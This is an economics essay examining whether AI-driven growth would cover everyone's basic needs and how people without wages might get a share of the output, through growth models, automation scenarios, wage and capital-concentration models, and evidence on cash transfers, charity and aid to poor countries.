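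No amount of growth settles the third claim, because multiplying every income by 100 leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Keynes argued only that growth could satisfy needs people feel regardless of what others have, such as hunger. He thought the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable. Alexander similarly says that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before a singularity would bring little more than pride. But he regards rule by a few technology owners as a serious danger to democracy and freedom, even if nobody is poor.

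Inequality can also make basic needs harder to meet when people compete for something that machines can't make more of, such as land in a particular place. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson imagined billions of tiny robot workers filling a single skyscraper and paying rents so high that most people could not afford to live near them. Someone whose income covers food and medicine many times over might then still be unable to afford a home in the city where they grew up.

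## Whether output would be enough to cover basic needs

The first premise compares output per person with the cost of basic needs, and either could change. The table shows how long the hundredfold rise in Scott Alexander's main example would take.

| Growth of output | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 78 years | 156 years |
| 10% a year | 24 years | 48 years |
| 30% a year | 9 years | 18 years |
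| Doubling every month | Just over 3 months | Under 7 months |

These times are for total output. If the population kept growing by 0.8% a year, roughly today's rate, output per person would take 213 years to rise a hundredfold at 3% growth, compared with 156 years for total output. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, so at that pace nobody now alive would see such a rise.

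### Machines as labour that people can build

Investment can add factories and machines but not the people to run them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. This limits how fast investment can make an economy grow. If machines could do all the work, investment would increase the supply of labor too. A 2020 review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek found that the results of growth models that assume this range from moderately faster growth to infinite output at a finite date.

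Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give three reasons to expect growth of 30% a year or more. The first combines machine labour with new ideas. Let K be all capital, including the machines that replace workers, and let A be technology. Then

Y = A·K^β and (1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ,

where I is spending on research, λ measures how much research responds to that spending, and φ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If research spending grows in step with capital, A eventually rises roughly as K^(λ/φ), so output rises as K^(β + λ/φ). When β + λ/φ is above 1, output grows hyperbolically.

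The best available estimate of λ/φ for the American economy is about 0.32. If doubling all the machines doubles output at a given level of technology, β is 1 and β + λ/φ is 1.32, so twice as many machines eventually produce about 2.5 times as much. Growth is still hyperbolic for any β above 0.68. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a software-only explosion, which needs a returns ratio above 1, because here the extra machines also produce goods directly.

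The second argument does without technical progress. Suppose a machine that replaces an average worker costs c dollars and people invest a fraction s of output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

The estimate of c, the cost of a year of brain-equivalent computing, depends on how much computing the brain does. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 2023 hardware prices, c is about $15,000, and an investment rate of 20%, which is normal for a rich country, is enough for 30% growth. If the brain does ten times as much computing, c is $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce to get the same growth. Growth in this model is proportional to s/c^0.7, where s is the investment rate, so if they still invested 20%, growth would be about 6%.

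The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, and an industrial welding robot alone costs around $100,000. The figure also assumes that chip prices don't rise when everyone wants to buy artificial workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, so an explosion would require a much larger chip industry. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that physical capital would become the scarce input once human thinking was no longer essential. Growth would then depend on how fast factories can build more factories.

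Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because any country that allowed it would gain so much. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s. One country's failure to keep its inventions at home is weak evidence about whether several governments could jointly limit data centres, which are much harder to smuggle.

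### Tasks that stay slow

Full automation matters to these results because a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. A builder with free architects' drawings and instant planning permission still has to wait for the electrician. As the other tasks get cheaper, wiring makes up more of the price of a house. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included it in a model of AI and found that such bottlenecks could keep growth at ordinary rates, though output could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

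Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple formula for its size. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share x of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − x)]^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. The lower it is, the less a surplus of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

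| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, 33% of costs | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything, 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, at which infinite productivity in 95% of the economy does not even quadruple output. But in the formula above, displaced workers stay idle. In their third argument, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all the people and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. With 10% of tasks left and σ at 0.5, output then rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold under the formula without this reallocation. The actual increase would probably fall between the two, since an unemployed programmer can learn to wire houses, but retraining takes time.

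The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, and got a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives his estimate of the increase in American output as 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or up to 1.56% with an investment boom. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got extra productivity growth of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his result.

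*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) observes that such estimates differ because they make different assumptions about which tasks AI reaches, how fast it spreads and whether it speeds up invention. Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound for a technology that automates a twentieth of the work, but it can't rule out one that automates most of it.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, using American data on automation since 1950. The condition for an explosion in their baseline case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, is that

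Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)] × [θₗ + θₖ·s/(1 − s)]

exceeds 1. Here λ/(1 − φ) measures the returns to research and equals one third, s is the share of income that goes to capital, and θₗ and θₖ measure how much new ideas improve workers and machines. (This φ has a different definition from the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation.) If machines keep improving as they have across private business, Φ is 0.95 and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, Φ is 2.06. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

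These dates could easily change. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, an approach they call a "heroic measurement", and they label the numbers preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to the paper, cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fast case, where the March version has 9.6%. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

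Bottlenecks also change who needs help. If people must always do some essential tasks, capital's share of income in the simulation eventually falls to zero and labour receives everything, because labour is the only thing still scarce. So if bottlenecks make growth too slow for the first premise, they also keep wages as a whole from collapsing. People who can't do the remaining jobs would still need help, but there would be many earners to tax to provide it.

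### The 44 trillion dollar scenario

Jack Clark told finance officials in Bangkok that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. That would mean average growth of just over 9% a year from current output of $30.77 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. Clark was citing the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute. Charles Jones also co-wrote the paper on weak links, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

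The increase is adjusted for inflation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the paper, gives the exact figure as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. Growth in the scenario starts slowly and reaches about 15% in the final year. At that pace, output would double every four and a half years and grow a hundredfold in another thirty years.

| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
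|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the economy done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output, in trillions of 2025 dollars | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

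In the extreme scenario, AI can do about 80% of knowledge work by 2030, and firms use it for 60% of what it can do. AI therefore does almost half of all knowledge work, which *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* (Financial Express, 2026) misreported as "almost all". The scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. By the paper's figures for mid-2026, people were using AI for about 1.4% of the tasks in the economy, so its use would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years to match the scenario.

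Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any scenario. They say that none is a prediction, but they think that none can yet be ruled out. Some of the economists who reviewed the draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. In a survey of 10,980 American adults, about 10% held views that matched it, while the median answers implied output 8.6% higher than without AI. Clark seems to doubt that AI will be adopted as quickly as his figure requires. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), he predicts that AI will become extremely good but enter the economy "more slowly".

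The model may also underestimate growth. It leaves out advanced robots, and while AI speeds up research, the resulting ideas do not automate any further work. Several reviewers thought the model understated how much AI could accelerate technical progress.

In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger, but labour's share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Total labour income is therefore almost unchanged, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.59 of today's output, and owners of capital receive the entire gain. A transfer of about 9% of output would restore what knowledge workers lose and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off than without AI. That is affordable, but it is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

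Less capable AI could leave much less to share. Korinek and colleagues also modeled a case with the substantial scenario's technology but the extreme scenario's disruption, in which the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns. Output in this case is 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating knowledge workers would use up 84% of the gain. Many people can therefore lose their jobs to AI without society becoming much richer, which is the worst case for the first premise.

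### What basic needs cost

The cost of covering basic needs depends heavily on the standard used. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty has been $3 a day since June 2025, in international dollars, which adjust for the lower prices in poor countries. In *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025), Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues estimated how much governments would have to pay out to lift nearly everyone above such a line, using household surveys from 23 countries that contain half of the world's poor.

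One estimate assumes that governments don't know exactly how poor each family is and must predict need from things they can observe, such as the size and condition of a home. Under this approach, cutting the poverty rate in the countries studied from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That is more than five times the total amount by which poor people's incomes fall short, because some money goes to people who don't need it, but about a fifth of the cost of paying everyone. Extended to the whole world, the estimate comes to about 0.3% of world output.

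People on slightly more than $3 a day are still very poor. A healthy diet alone cost an average of $4.46 a day in 2024, according to United Nations agencies. The American government's poverty guideline is much higher, at $32,150 a year for a family of four in 2025, or about $8,000 a person. World output per person is around $25,000 a year in international dollars. The next table shows how much it would cost to give the full amount to everyone on Earth, rich or poor, if population and the prices of basic needs stayed the same.

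| Standard | Share of output today | After tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| A healthy diet, at $4.46 a day | 7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| American poverty guideline, family of four | 32% | 3% | 0.3% |

World output already far exceeds the cost of basic needs by the lower standards, but not by the American standard, which would take a third of it. That is a larger share than most governments collect in tax, and people also have to set aside part of output to replace worn-out machines and buildings. Tenfold growth would be enough for output to far exceed the cost by the American standard too, and would take about 24 years at 10% a year.

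Money is a poor measure of whether the planet could physically supply everyone, so some researchers estimate the energy required instead. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues listed what a decent life requires, including 15 square metres of living space per person, 50 litres of clean water a day, enough food, schooling, hospitals, transport and a phone. They then calculated the energy needed to provide it all with the most efficient technology available. The total was 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, equivalent to running a 485-watt appliance continuously. For the ten billion people expected by 2050, that is 149 exajoules a year, over 60% less than the world uses now.

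This figure is close to a minimum, since it assumes the best equipment everywhere and almost no luxury consumption. Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues (2021) still got a similar annual figure, about 156 exajoules in 2040, from assumptions closer to how regions build and travel today. They estimated that building the missing houses, roads and water systems would take about 290 exajoules more in total, which is less than the world uses in a year. For materials, Jhuliana Vélez-Henao and Stefan Pauliuk (2023) estimated a need of about 6 tonnes per person a year, with a range of 3 to 14. The world now extracts about 12 tonnes per person a year.

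These studies make it very likely that there are enough energy and materials to meet everyone's basic needs without any growth. But they don't count labour. A hospital, for example, spends a small part of its budget on electricity and most of the rest on staff.

### Needs that may not get cheaper

American prices since 2000 show how little technical progress has done to make some necessities more affordable. The rounded figures below compare yearly averages for 2000 and 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Average hourly pay for ordinary workers rose by about 115% over that period.

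| | Change in price | Change in hours of work needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer prices | +82% | −15% |
| Food | +97% | −8% |
| Medical care | +116% | About the same |
| Rent | +129% | +7% |

Television prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2000, but tenants have to work slightly longer to pay the rent than they did then. Statistics probably overstate the rise in medical prices, because it is hard to adjust for better treatments. The share of disposable income that Americans spend on food fell from about 17% in 1960 to a little over 10% now. If housing, food and education halved in price every two years, as Altman predicted, it would be a complete break with this record.

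The main obstacle for housing is land, which machines can't make more of. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found in *No Price Like Home* (2017) that land accounted for about 80% of the rise in house prices across 14 rich countries after the Second World War. If people keep spending the same share of rising incomes on a fixed amount of land, its price rises as fast as output, so growth never makes land more affordable.

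Land is scarce in particular places more than in general. Much of what people pay for in a city is access to jobs, which someone living on a transfer no longer needs. Cheap construction where land is plentiful could meet the need for shelter, though it would move people away from their families and doctors. Governments could also let builders put more homes on each plot, which many cities now forbid.

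Care is expensive because it takes people's time. If a nurse needs an hour to bathe and dress a patient, and nurses' pay rises with output per person, then a society a hundred times richer pays a hundred times as much for that hour, and the share of output needed for care does not fall. American health spending grew from 5% of output in 1960 to about 18% in 2024, partly for this reason, though an older population and new treatments also contributed.

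But this problem and a general collapse of wages can't both fully happen. Wages would collapse either because machines could do nearly all work, including most nursing, or because so many displaced people were competing for the remaining jobs, and care would become cheap in both cases. Partial automation is the difficult case. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay in 2030 is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations is 34% higher. An hour of a knowledge worker's pay then buys about a third less of a nurse's or plumber's time (0.885/1.336 = 0.66).

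Machines may also compete with people for energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The 2024 figure equals 1.5 exajoules, a hundredth of what ten billion people would need according to the decent-living studies. If chips became no more efficient, a hundredfold increase in computing would therefore use as much energy as meeting everyone's basic needs. Owners of profitable machines could outbid poor households for electricity long before there was physically too little for both.

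Waste heat also limits the output of the whole economy. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If output rose a hundredfold and energy use rose with it, the waste heat would come to about 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels and wind turbines mostly avoid this, since they capture energy that would have ended up as heat anyway. A forecast of hundredfold growth has to assume either that the energy comes from sources like these or that growth comes from better products that need no extra energy.

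### There is already enough

The world's farms supply close to 3,000 kilocalories of food per person a day, and an average person needs about 2,350. Yet the United Nations' 2025 report on food security estimates that about 673 million people were hungry in 2024 and 2.6 billion could not afford a healthy diet. The World Bank estimates that a little over 800 million people, about one in ten, were living on less than $3 a day in 2025. Ending that poverty would take 0.3% of world output.

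Output is therefore already enough to cover a bare minimum for everyone, so by that standard the first premise is true today and would remain true even if AI never raised growth. Some people still go hungry because of how output is distributed. A hundredfold rise in output would reduce the cost of ending extreme poverty from 0.3% of output to 0.003%. That would make it much easier for a reluctant government or donor to pay, but 0.3% is already small, so a lower cost alone may not persuade them.

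Supporters of growth can reply that it has reduced poverty far more than transfers have. By the same World Bank line, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, so the number has fallen by almost two thirds while the population grew by half. China accounts for a large part of the fall. This is strong evidence that growth can meet basic needs, but growth did so mainly by raising what poor people earned from farms, factories and shops. The argument from general prosperity is about a world in which growth no longer raises poor people's earnings from work.

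## How people without wages would get a share

People can starve while there is food for sale nearby. Amartya Sen (1981), in *Poverty and famines*, explained this through "entitlements", meaning all the food a person can lawfully get by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from others. A review in the London Review of Books, also titled *Poverty and Famines*, compares a sharecropper paid in food with a labourer paid in money. If food prices rise sharply, the labourer goes hungry before the sharecropper, and so does a barber or a fisherman.

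Sen's main case was Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. The famine of 1943 killed two to three million of them, according to the economist Osmani. The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. Wartime spending had raised incomes in the city, but rural wages rose far less than the price of rice. Sen estimated that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. Bowbrick cites this estimate in *Professor Sen's version* in order to dispute it.

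*Peter Bowbrick on Famine* replies that one group can't physically eat so much extra that most of the population goes hungry. Whether this defeats Sen depends on how many people went short. If half of Bengal had lost half its food, the other half would have had to eat 50% more, which is absurd. If a tenth had lost half its food, everyone else would have needed to eat only about 6% more, and hoarding could explain part of that. Supply probably fell somewhat, because a cyclone and a fungal disease damaged the 1942 winter crop and Japan's conquest of Burma cut off imports. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda concluded that the shortage was real but modest, and that the authorities could have covered it if they had not put the war first. On either account, people who lived by selling their labour died in large numbers, while landowners with their own rice mostly survived.

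The second premise of the argument from general prosperity, that people without wages will get a share, is about entitlements in Sen's sense. Wages are the main entitlement of most working-age people, and machines could eliminate them without reducing the food supply. People would then have to rely on whatever wages remained, along with property income, transfers and charity.

### Wages as machines take over more tasks

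David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers. Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that Ricardo had changed his mind by 1821. Both opinions can be right at different stages of automation.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a collection of small tasks, each of which the economy needs. Machines can do a fraction Φ of them, and only people can do the rest. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output per worker Y and the wage w are then

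Y = 1 / [Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²] and w = Y²(1 − Φ)².

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, machines take over some tasks and workers concentrate on the others. Pay rises with output because human work is still scarce. Once machines do about 70% of tasks, too many workers are competing for those that remain. At 91%, the wage has fallen to what a machine earns its owner, and people begin to compete with machines for tasks. By then, pay has dropped by almost four fifths from its peak, although output has kept growing.

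These formulas apply only while a worker earns more than a machine, which requires more than Φ/(1 − Φ) machines per worker. That means more than 10 machines per worker when 91% of tasks are automated, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment adds machines fast enough to keep up with automation. They may rise forever if enough tasks always remain that only people can do, but no amount of investment keeps them up if machines can do everything.

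Wages also depend on the speed of automation. In one simulation in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), full automation arrives within five years and wages start to collapse in year 3. In another, a burst of automation lowers wages, but they recover as investment catches up, because a long tail of difficult tasks remains.

The cost of the machine determines how far wages can fall. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling with the price of computers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gets a milder result. He assumes that the amount of computing needed to replace a given worker eventually stops falling, and in his model the value of what a unit of computing produces also levels off. Each worker then earns what it would cost to replace them with computing, which on average is more than people earned before AGI. Labour's share of output still goes to zero, because computing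 grows without limit while the number of workers does not. Despite the higher average, someone whose skills take little computing to reproduce would earn very little.

Wages are still the largest of the four channels. In the United States, labour's share of nonfarm business output fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to a new low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. An index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies a further fall to about 52.4% in the third quarter. Worldwide, output per hour rose 58% between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose 53%, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024).

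Gregory Daco, an EY-Parthenon economist cited in Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), traces the recent American decline mainly to older automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute most of the decline to AI. Pay can also rise while workers' share of income falls, as the first half of the table shows.

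Wages already don't reach children, people too old or ill to work, or the 186 million people whom the International Labour Organization expects to be unemployed in 2026 (reported in Lennon 2026). To keep wages high after machines could do everything, societies would have to reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing. They also find that slowing automation would help workers considerably but would reduce output by a growing fraction. At some point it would be cheaper to let the machines work and pay people directly.

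### Owning capital

Someone who owns enough shares does not need a wage, but ownership is much more concentrated than income. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put it at 0.42 for American income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of the world's adults own three quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%.

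Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect automation to make this much worse. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because workers can use only so many tools, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable. If machines needed no workers, owners could reinvest their profits in more machines without driving down the return, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

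If everyone's wealth were in the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for American income would then rise to about 0.75. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the American figure could reach 0.95, because shares would gain the most and few people own them. The gap could keep widening after that if the rich went on saving more and earning more. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

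Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but thinks it would reach 100% only in extreme cases, where either people have no advantage left at any task or the return on capital stays high however much capital there is. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, the return on new machines must stay at or above 33% a year forever. Once returns fall below that, investment only replaces what wears out, and labour keeps some share of income.

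This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must reach zero, but it is less comforting to someone without a wage. If capital's share stopped at 70%, labour would still earn 30% of a larger economy, but all of that income might go to the people who could do the remaining jobs. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains more broadly that Trammell and Patel's essay rests on unstated assumptions, some of them false or absurd. They do state one condition, that the world becomes stable enough for families to keep their fortunes for generations, but nobody can count on that.

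For basic needs, the situation of people who own nothing matters more than the Gini coefficient. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, usually their own homes, and Trammell and Patel note that a cheap house gains almost no value from automation. A paid-off house still provides shelter, one of the largest costs for a person without wages, so tenants with no savings would be in the worst position.

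Governments could give such people capital before they need it. Under a law passed in July 2025, the American government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. If those investments grew a hundredfold with the economy, each account would hold $100,000. But the programme leaves out everyone born earlier, including everyone working today. People who spend all they earn can't save to buy shares themselves, so spreading ownership widely would require public money or a transfer of existing shares.

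### Transfers from states and public funds

Rich countries already make large transfers. Public social spending averages about 21% of output in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Low-income countries spend about 0.8% of output on social protection, excluding health care. Nearly half the world's people receive no cash benefit from a social protection scheme.

Many of these systems also depend on the wages they would have to replace. Payroll taxes supply about a third of American federal revenue and personal income taxes about half, much of that from wages. Unemployment insurance normally requires a work record and is meant to support people until they find another job. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax something else and pay people who had never worked. Even if a much richer economy had to transfer only the 1% in Scott Alexander's example, the government would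 need a way to collect it.

Alaska has the longest record of paying everyone from a common asset. The state has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s, and since 1982 the fund has paid an equal yearly dividend to every eligible resident, including children. To be eligible, a person must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, far too little to live on. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while spending from the dividend created jobs for others.

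The fund shows that a government can turn a resource into a payment that almost everyone receives without a means test, but not that the payment can be large. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need $240,000 per recipient to provide $1,000 a month. For the roughly 267 million adults in the United States, that comes to $64 trillion, close to the value of all listed American companies at the end of 2025. Norway's oil fund holds more than $350,000 per citizen, but Norway has only 5.6 million people and spends the returns through its ordinary budget.

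OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, tested larger payments. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, a randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month for three years and the others received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those on $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They also spent about $310 a month more, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. Their stress fell and their food security improved in the first year, but both effects had largely faded by the second.

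In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is running a trial that lasts much longer. Researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups:

- In 44 villages, every adult receives about $0.75 a day for twelve years.
- In 80 villages, every adult received the same amount for two years.
- In 71 villages, every adult received about $500 at once.
- The other 100 villages received nothing.

Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported results in 2023, from about two years after the payments began. People did not work less overall, but many moved from jobs on other people's farms to their own businesses. Villages promised twelve years of payments started more businesses than those promised two, even though both had received the same amount by then. Some recipients pooled their payments in savings clubs so that members could take turns making a large purchase. Knowing that the money would keep coming evidently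 changed what people were willing to do with it. This is the best evidence in these studies for a lasting income rather than temporary help.

The trials showed that most people would not stop working if they were guaranteed an income of these amounts, which had long been a worry about such schemes. That worry would hardly matter if machines had taken the jobs. The main problem would then be how to finance a scheme for a whole country, and trials funded from outside the community don't test that.

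Payments from a donor in California make a Kenyan village richer as a whole, because the villagers aren't taxed to fund them and can spend the money on goods from elsewhere. In an earlier GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues found that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices hardly changed. A national scheme mostly moves spending power from some residents to others. It could discourage investment if it taxed investors, and it could raise rents if millions of tenants received the extra money in cities that built no more homes. A trial with a thousand people scattered across two states is too small to affect rents. A trial with an end date also can't show how people would behave if they expected payments for life, or whether voters would keep funding them.

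### Charity

Americans gave $592.5 billion to charity in 2024, according to the Giving USA Foundation, or about 2% of national output. Divided equally among American adults, that would be about $2,200 each. But churches and other religious organisations received about a quarter, and universities, hospitals and museums received much of the rest. Human services organisations, which include food banks and shelters, received about 15%, and organisations working on international affairs received about 6%.

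Donors choose whom to help, so charity tends to miss people they never meet or don't sympathise with. Charity would have to become much less selective to provide an income for everyone. GiveDirectly shows that donors can fund plain cash payments, although its Kenyan trial covers fewer people than a small town.

Great wealth does not automatically lead to more giving. American foundations must spend about 5% of their assets each year. At the 45% growth rate in Hanson's example, a foundation that spent only this minimum would give away a ninth of its income and keep the rest. Trammell and Patel therefore expect slow-spending foundations and family trusts to own a growing share of the economy. The law could set a higher minimum, which would put more of the money to use.

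A company can also commit in advance to sharing its profits. OpenAI's early investors accepted a cap on their returns of 100 times their investment, with all further profit going to its non-profit arm. Astral Codex Ten observes that this could have turned most of the gains from superintelligence into something like a public income, though the non-profit's purpose was never clear. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave its foundation a stake of about 26%, which is still one of the largest charitable endowments in the world. But investors and employees would now receive most of any extreme gain, and the foundation rather than the public would decide who benefits from the rest.

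### Countries that own little of the new capital

All the American schemes above would pay people in the United States. For most of the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. If machines can do the labour, this advantage disappears. Trammell and Patel write that, to a first approximation, each country's relative income would stay in proportion to its starting capital per person. Trammell repeats the prediction in Forethought's interview *will automation cause runaway inequality*.

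Automation would come at a bad time for the countries with the youngest populations. Lennon reports that the International Labour Organization projects job growth of 3.1% in low-income countries in 2026, compared with 0.5% in upper-middle-income ones. Most families in low-income countries have little to sell except their labour. Migrant workers also sent home about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, roughly three times all foreign aid. Those payments come out of wages, so they would shrink if automation reduced pay where the migrants work.

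Poor countries could still get some income from natural resources. Trammell and Patel dismiss this as a way to catch up, since resources account for only about 5% of world income and foreigners own much of what lies in poor countries, including about half in South Africa. But 5% is many times the 0.3% of world income that would end extreme poverty. The poorest countries own only some of the world's resources, however, and governments with oil or minerals have often failed to share the proceeds.

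They might also attract the machines. Once factories no longer need skilled workers, owners can build them almost anywhere, including in countries that now have little industry. But owners can also more easily leave a country that taxes them. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, the first raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the second. At a return of 5%, the second country has twice as much of the capital as the first after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes less than a year.

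The remaining option is for rich countries to pay. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that low-income countries would need another $308.5 billion a year to provide basic social protection. That is about half of their own output but less than 0.3% of the world's. Official aid from the main donor countries came to $212 billion in 2024, 7% less than the year before in real terms, and covered many purposes besides income support. The missing sum is already nearly trivial for rich countries, and a large rise in their output would make it trivial, but their record so far gives no reason to think they would automatically pay it.

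### Who would pay and who would receive

The table compares the main proposals under discussion in 2026 by what each would need to fund the same income from today's economy. That income is $1,000 a month for every American adult, which would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about 10% of current output. The exception is the universal high income, for which the table uses $100,000 a year.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it would take today | Who receives |
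|---|---|---|---|
| National wealth fund, which OpenAI proposed | AI companies, plus whoever else finances the fund | $64 trillion in assets, paying out 5% a year | Citizens of the country with the fund |
| Progressive tax on capital, which Trammell and Patel favour | Owners, with the richest paying the highest rates | About 26% of all capital income | In principle everyone, if countries agree to share the revenue |
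| Flat tax on consumption, paid back equally | Everyone, in proportion to spending | About 15% of all consumer spending | Everyone in the country, equally |
| Tax on the use of AI, at 3% of sales | AI companies and their customers | $107 trillion in AI sales | Residents of the country that collects it |
| Universal high income, which Musk predicts | Not stated | 87% of national output | Everyone, though Musk has not said in which countries |

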